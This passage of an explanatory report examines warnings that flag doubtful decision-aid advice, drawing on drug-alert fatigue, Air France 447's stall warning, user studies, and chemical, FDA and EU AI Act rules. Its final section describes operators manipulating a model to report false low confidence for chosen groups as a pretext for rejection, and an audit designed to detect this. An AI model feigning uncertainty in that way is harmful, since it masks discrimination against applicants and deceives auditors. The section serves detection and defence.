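Withholding the scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have read a missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it was not. The remaining scores may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. For example, a doctor who sees "heart failure: likely" and no score for pneumonia could easily forget the antibiotics.

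Part of this effect could come from the order of the cases, because those without AI always came first. Missed treatments also rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool, compared with 2 points among those who had, though the second group included more physicians and older people. Even so, the study undermines a common assumption in simulations of deferral, including the tests of CoDoC, that people decide a deferred case as they would without AI.

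When scores were misleading, withholding them still worked somewhat better than showing them. Withholding seems the safer default for flagged advice that is wrong more often than right, provided the notice tells users what they still have to check. For example, "Pneumonia not assessed: decide separately whether to give antibiotics" is harder to mistake for a negative result than "the model defers to you".

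### Too many warnings

Hospitals have long used software that warns doctors about the drugs they prescribe. These alerts are about the doctor's own order, not a computer's advice, but they show what happens when people see warnings all day. Doctors can override an alert by dismissing it and keeping the order. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, they overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%.

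A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are careless. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that the alert may be a duplicate, or that the doctor may have a good reason for the order. At one academic medical center, staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. A doctor might have overridden all of those insignificant alerts without making a mistake.

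*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that if overriding becomes a habit, doctors may also dismiss the few alerts that matter. A British study described in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* found that nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than ten. The nurses assessed themselves, and busy wards may differ in other ways, so the alerts were not necessarily the cause. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that doctors were more likely to override an alert with each additional one. But many of these alerts concerned repeat prescriptions for painkillers that the patient already tolerated, which is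 a sensible reason to override.

The medical center with 48 alerts per admission redesigned its system and cut the number by 75%, and staff then accepted the alerts more readily. If the redesign kept all the significant alerts, about four of the remaining 12 were significant, compared with four of 48 before. The higher acceptance is encouraging, but it doesn't show that fewer patients were harmed. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes how another hospital surveyed its physicians about 35 types of alert and then removed two that it considered low-risk, including one that only notified doctors that they had prescribed a powerful drug.

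Choosing which alerts to remove is hard because physicians disagree about which ones are safe to lose. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* mentions a machine-learning program that predicted which alerts doctors would override, with 91% to 96% accuracy. That is only modestly better than always predicting an override, which would be right 87% of the time at the median override rate. Such a program would also repeat doctors' mistakes, because it can't distinguish an important alert they routinely dismiss from a useless one.

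This is a reason for metarules to flag advice selectively, even when each flag is only a small burden. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, about three-quarters of flag A's warnings would be false, and users would soon learn to expect false alarms.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. After ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot flying pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, so the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

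The plane's stall warning used sensors that measured this angle, called the angle of attack. The sensors need enough airflow to work, so the system included a validity rule. ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447* reprints an account by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, which gives the rule. In the form of a metarule, it reads:

> IF the measured speed is below 60 knots,
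> THEN treat the angle of attack as invalid and ignore it.

About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the measured speeds fell so low that the system treated them as invalid, and the stall warning stopped even though the plane was still stalled. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speeds became valid again and the warning returned. Raising the nose, which was the wrong response, could stop the warning.

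The rule was reasonable as a judgement about the sensor data. The fault was that the warning stayed silent both when there was no stall and when the system could not tell. The same could happen with the chest-infection aid. A program that tests whether the aid's advice is fragile might need a complete record and do nothing if the X-ray is missing. The doctor would then see no flag, just as if the advice had passed the test. A metarule should therefore have a third output, such as "check not possible", for cases it cannot judge.

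Nobody can know whether a stall warning that kept sounding would have saved the plane, since the crew had not responded to it earlier. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the pilots never mentioned it. The plane also had no direct display of the angle of attack. Lacagnina's *Sustained Stall* describes a startled crew who recognised that they had lost reliable speed readings but did not carry out the checklist for that problem. *Flying* reported that the BEA's final report mainly concerned training and the crew's expectations, though it also recommended a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds.

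### Does the absence of a flag reassure people too much?

Users have reason to trust unflagged advice somewhat more, because a good flag leaves fewer errors in it. But flag A still misses 120 of the aid's 300 errors, and users who take the absence of a flag as approval may stop looking for them.

Suppose that users without flags catch and correct a quarter of all the errors, which gives 775 right decisions in 1,000. With flag A, they get 60% of the 250 flagged cases right. If they still catch a quarter of the unflagged errors, the total rises to 810. If they stop checking unflagged advice, the total is 780, only 5 more than without flags. Users who caught a third of the errors without flags would drop from 800 right decisions to 780 if they stopped checking unflagged advice.

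The experiment by Kim and colleagues offers a partial test, because people in two groups saw hedges on only half of the answers.

| Answers people saw | Agreement with unhedged answers | Accuracy on unhedged answers |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges on any answer | 81% | 64% |
| First-person hedges on half | 80% | 74% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 85% | 69% |

Accuracy on the unhedged answers was higher in both groups, whereas it should have fallen if missing hedges had falsely reassured people. Perhaps seeing some hedges made people more careful with every answer. The agreement figures differ too little to show whether people were falsely reassured, but one participant described that reaction: "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." Eight questions may also be too few for people to start taking a missing hedge as a sign that an answer is reliable.

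Other evidence is more worrying. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed thought high confidence meant the AI had already verified its answer, so there was no need to check it again. The people who saw a score for each reasoning step also checked fewer outside sources. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), all six ways of displaying factuality scores made people trust the model more than a plain answer did. Trust fell among people who had initially thought the answer accurate and rose among those who had not. Some of that shift would be expected anyway, because people who give an extreme rating first tend to give a more moderate one next.

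The closest comparison to a missing flag may be automation that fails without warning. General Aviation News (2009) describes a study in which Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use an air traffic control simulator with one of four levels of automation. When the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it were worse at detecting collisions. The study tested the loss of a whole system rather than a single flag, so it doesn't show how much a metarule would reduce checking. A developer could measure that directly by planting errors in unflagged advice during training exercises and comparing how many of them users catch with the flags on and off.

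## Which rules and standards require such warnings?

None of the three sets of rules discussed here requires a decision aid to tell users that they should probably ignore its advice in a particular case, as a metarule does. European chemicals law makes companies check each computer prediction that they submit in place of a laboratory test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that some clinical software show doctors which of a patient's data are missing. The EU's AI Act requires a general statement of a system's limits, such as a manual might contain, and gives people the power to override the system, but it doesn't explicitly require warnings about individual cases.

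### Checking each prediction about a chemical

In 2004, the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on what information should accompany a computer model of chemical toxicity when regulators consider it. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* lists five items: the property the model predicts, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, measures of how well the model fits and predicts, and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism. The domain is included because every such model gives reliable predictions only for some chemical structures, properties and mechanisms.

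These principles apply to the model, so a developer can meet them with a document written before anyone asks about a particular compound. Regulators found that this wasn't enough. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) warns that "even a valid model can produce unacceptable predictions" and adds four principles for individual predictions. The inputs must be correct, the compound must fall within the model's domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the result must suit the regulatory purpose.

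The regulator receives a report on the model, written by its developer, and a report on the particular prediction, written by whoever used the model. An assessor then records whether the prediction meets each item on a checklist and can rate the uncertainty as low, medium or high. Some items count for more than others, and how much uncertainty the assessor can accept depends on the purpose. A prediction too uncertain to show that a compound is safe might still help a regulator decide which compounds to test first.

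REACH, the EU's chemicals law, makes staying within a model's domain a legal condition for using its predictions in place of tests. According to reachonline.eu's *Qualitative or Quantitative structure-activity relationship ((Q)SAR)*, a company may use a prediction if the model is scientifically valid, the substance falls within the model's domain, the result is adequate for classifying the substance or assessing its risk, and the company documents the method properly. If the substance falls outside the domain, the company needs other evidence, such as a test, however high the model's confidence.

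The developer chooses how to define the domain, and a domain based on the range of each property may include a compound that a stricter, distance-based one would exclude. The 2004 principles require a defined domain but don't prescribe a method, and their notes recommended further work on methods. The assessor has another chance to catch such a compound in the separate question about reliability.

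When regulators screen a whole database and cannot assess each prediction, the OECD lets them use only the checklist for the model. But when a prediction would replace a test, this system comes closer to a binding metarule than either of the other two, because the company that wants to avoid paying for the test has to show that the case is covered, and a regulator with time to check can disagree.

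### Missing data in American clinical software

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision aids from regulation as medical devices if they meet four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines, and use it to support a health professional's decisions. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

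The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how developers can meet the last criterion. The product's general documentation can cover much of the information, including the intended patients, the inputs the software needs, and how its developers built and tested it. But the FDA recommends that the output for each patient show relevant "knowns/unknowns", such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. In one example, software that lists treatments for kidney failure indicates whether the patient's record lacked any expected information. In another, software that uses the step counts of patients with lung disease identifies days without data and large day-to-day variations.

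The September 2022 version, which Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) reprints despite its title, has the same examples and the same sentence about missing data, word for word. The FDA replaced it on 6 January 2026 and made a minor correction on 29 January. The important changes concern other matters:

| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, corrupted or unexpected data | Output should show them | Same |
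| Software that gives one recommendation instead of a list | Regulated as a device | FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score for a disease | Regulated as a device | Same exception, for example for long-term heart risk but not risk in the next 24 hours |
| Description of the algorithm | Its logic or methods | The general approach, in detail suited to the user |
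| Amount of information | No specific advice | Put the most relevant first and avoid overload |

Critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the law and held back innovation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA loosened several of the guidance's conditions but kept the one closest to a metarule.

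That condition matters more now that an exempt aid can give a single answer. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA warned that doctors are more likely to accept a suggestion uncritically when software gives one answer than when it gives a list. The 2026 version omits this warning, although it still discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. One of its new examples allows software to give a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". The developers of the chest-infection aid could not use the aid's own probabilities to show that the alternatives are improbable, because a model that leaves out blood clots in effect gives them a probability of zero.

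The FDA's recommendation is not binding, and developers may find another way to let doctors review the basis for the advice. It also applies only to software whose developers seek the exemption. Sepsis alarms, systems that read mammograms, and software that advises patients directly remain devices. The guidance doesn't cover the requirements for devices, so it leaves open whether these systems should also warn about missing data.

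Software for urgent decisions cannot qualify because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. A list of missing inputs would probably also take too long to interpret, so the doctor would need a shorter warning or none.

### The power to override in the EU

The AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 13* sets out what the company that supplies such a system (the provider) must tell the organisation that uses it (the deployer). The instructions for use must state the accuracy the provider found in testing and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also describe circumstances that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups.

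The provider writes all this before the system processes the case. Article 13 also requires that deployers be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A provider could meet that duty partly by flagging doubtful cases, but the article doesn't require this.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must also enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, detect malfunctions and remain aware of automation bias. These overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output "in any particular situation". These duties apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

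The law allows doctors to disregard an AI system's advice, but it doesn't provide metarules for when they should. Doctors need that guidance, since the clinicians in the gastrointestinal bleeding study were free to disregard the AI and did so too often.

Article 14 does require a check on individual cases for remote biometric identification, which recognises people from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Checking every match takes more staff time than checking only those the system flags as doubtful, but it doesn't depend on the system detecting its own errors.

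None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. Under the original timetable, all the Act's rules would have taken effect by 2 August 2027. The Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and the EU published the final version on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the changes to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national systems for checking compliance, which had made the Act more burdensome than expected.

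The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates for the high-risk rules. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A high-risk diagnostic aid would normally fall under the later date. Even then, the Commission can limit duties under the Act where a product's own safety law gives equivalent protection.

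### A limit in the manual and a warning on the case

Suppose a manual correctly states that an aid is 70% accurate. If the aid also has flag A from the earlier example, its advice is right in 28% of flagged cases and 84% of the others. A doctor who has only the manual knows the average but can't tell which kind of case this is.

A general limit works well if the user can easily tell when it applies. For example, a doctor who reads "not tested on children" can see whether the patient is a child. A general limit works less well if someone would have to rerun the model to find out whether the limit matters. The invented messages below show what a doctor might learn about the three chest-infection patients from a manual, from a list of missing data, and from the metarules described earlier.

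| Patient | Limit in the manual | Missing data shown with the advice | Flag from a metarule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, without an X-ray or urine test | "Less accurate without an X-ray" | "X-ray and urine test missing" | "One-in-three chance that the missing tests would reverse this advice" |
| Second, whose advice depends on the urine marker | "Marker rate estimated from 100 viral patients" | Nothing missing | "Advice reverses if the marker rate is above 3.1% instead of 2%" |
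| Third, with a blood clot | "Considers only bacterial and viral infection" | Nothing missing | No flag |

The list of missing data is useful for the first patient, but it would look much the same for the fourth, whose missing results could not change the advice. It doesn't help with the second patient unless the developer counts badly estimated numbers in the model as "unknowns".

For the patient with the blood clot, only the manual gives the doctor a reason to look further, so a case-level flag can't replace a general statement of limits. The developer could display the statement beside every recommendation, but doctors may stop reading a message that never changes, as they do with routine drug alerts.

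### Why would a developer warn anyone?

Regulation can give developers a reason to disclose weaknesses, which Lehner and colleagues thought they were unlikely to advertise. An American developer that reports missing data has a better case for avoiding device regulation, so the disclosure benefits the developer as well as doctors. But the developer gains nothing further by adding that the advice should probably be ignored.

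In chemicals regulation, developers have a reason to claim a wide domain for their models, because a model that covers more compounds can spare its users more tests. But a wider domain helps little if assessors reject poorly supported predictions. Under the AI Act, the easiest option for a provider may be to list many circumstances that could reduce accuracy, which could satisfy a lawyer without helping a doctor decide about a particular patient.

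A hospital could ask a supplier for more than the FDA or the AI Act calls for. If the supplier had to report the share of cases flagged and the aid's separate error rates for flagged and unflagged cases, the hospital could work out whether its own doctors would do better than the aid on the flagged cases. A supplier whose aid gave no warnings could not provide these figures. Suppliers could then compete on warnings that might otherwise look like admissions of weakness.

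### Pretending to be uncertain

Some operators may have the opposite motive and overstate the system's uncertainty. For example, a lender that wants to avoid applicants from one district could make its model report low confidence about them, then cite that uncertainty as the reason for turning them away. Rabanser and colleagues (2025) showed in *Confidential Guardian* that such abuse is practical by lowering a model's confidence for chosen kinds of cases.

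They also proposed an audit, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) summarizes. The audit starts with a calibration check on a reference set of cases. Suppose the lender's model reports 55% confidence in its predictions for 100 applicants from the district. If 90 of those predictions are right, rather than about 55, the model is far more reliable than its confidence scores indicate.

A dishonest lender might respond by showing the auditor invented scores. The audit therefore includes a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The lender proves that the reported confidence scores came from the model it actually uses, while keeping the model secret. Rabanser and colleagues found that the combination was effective against the abuse they had demonstrated.

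The calibration check needs enough reference cases from the people affected. Suppose the model reports 55% confidence for each of 1,000 applicants, only 50 of them from the targeted district. If it is correct for 90% of those 50 and 55% of the others, its overall accuracy is about 57%, so it looks well calibrated. An auditor would notice the problem only by checking the district separately or by searching for groups with unusually large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

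A model that reports its uncertainty accurately can also exclude people. If the lender has few records from the district, the model's predictions for people who live there may be uncertain, and it would pass the audit while abstaining for most of them. A regulator would therefore need to know how often the system abstains for each group and what happens to those people afterwards.
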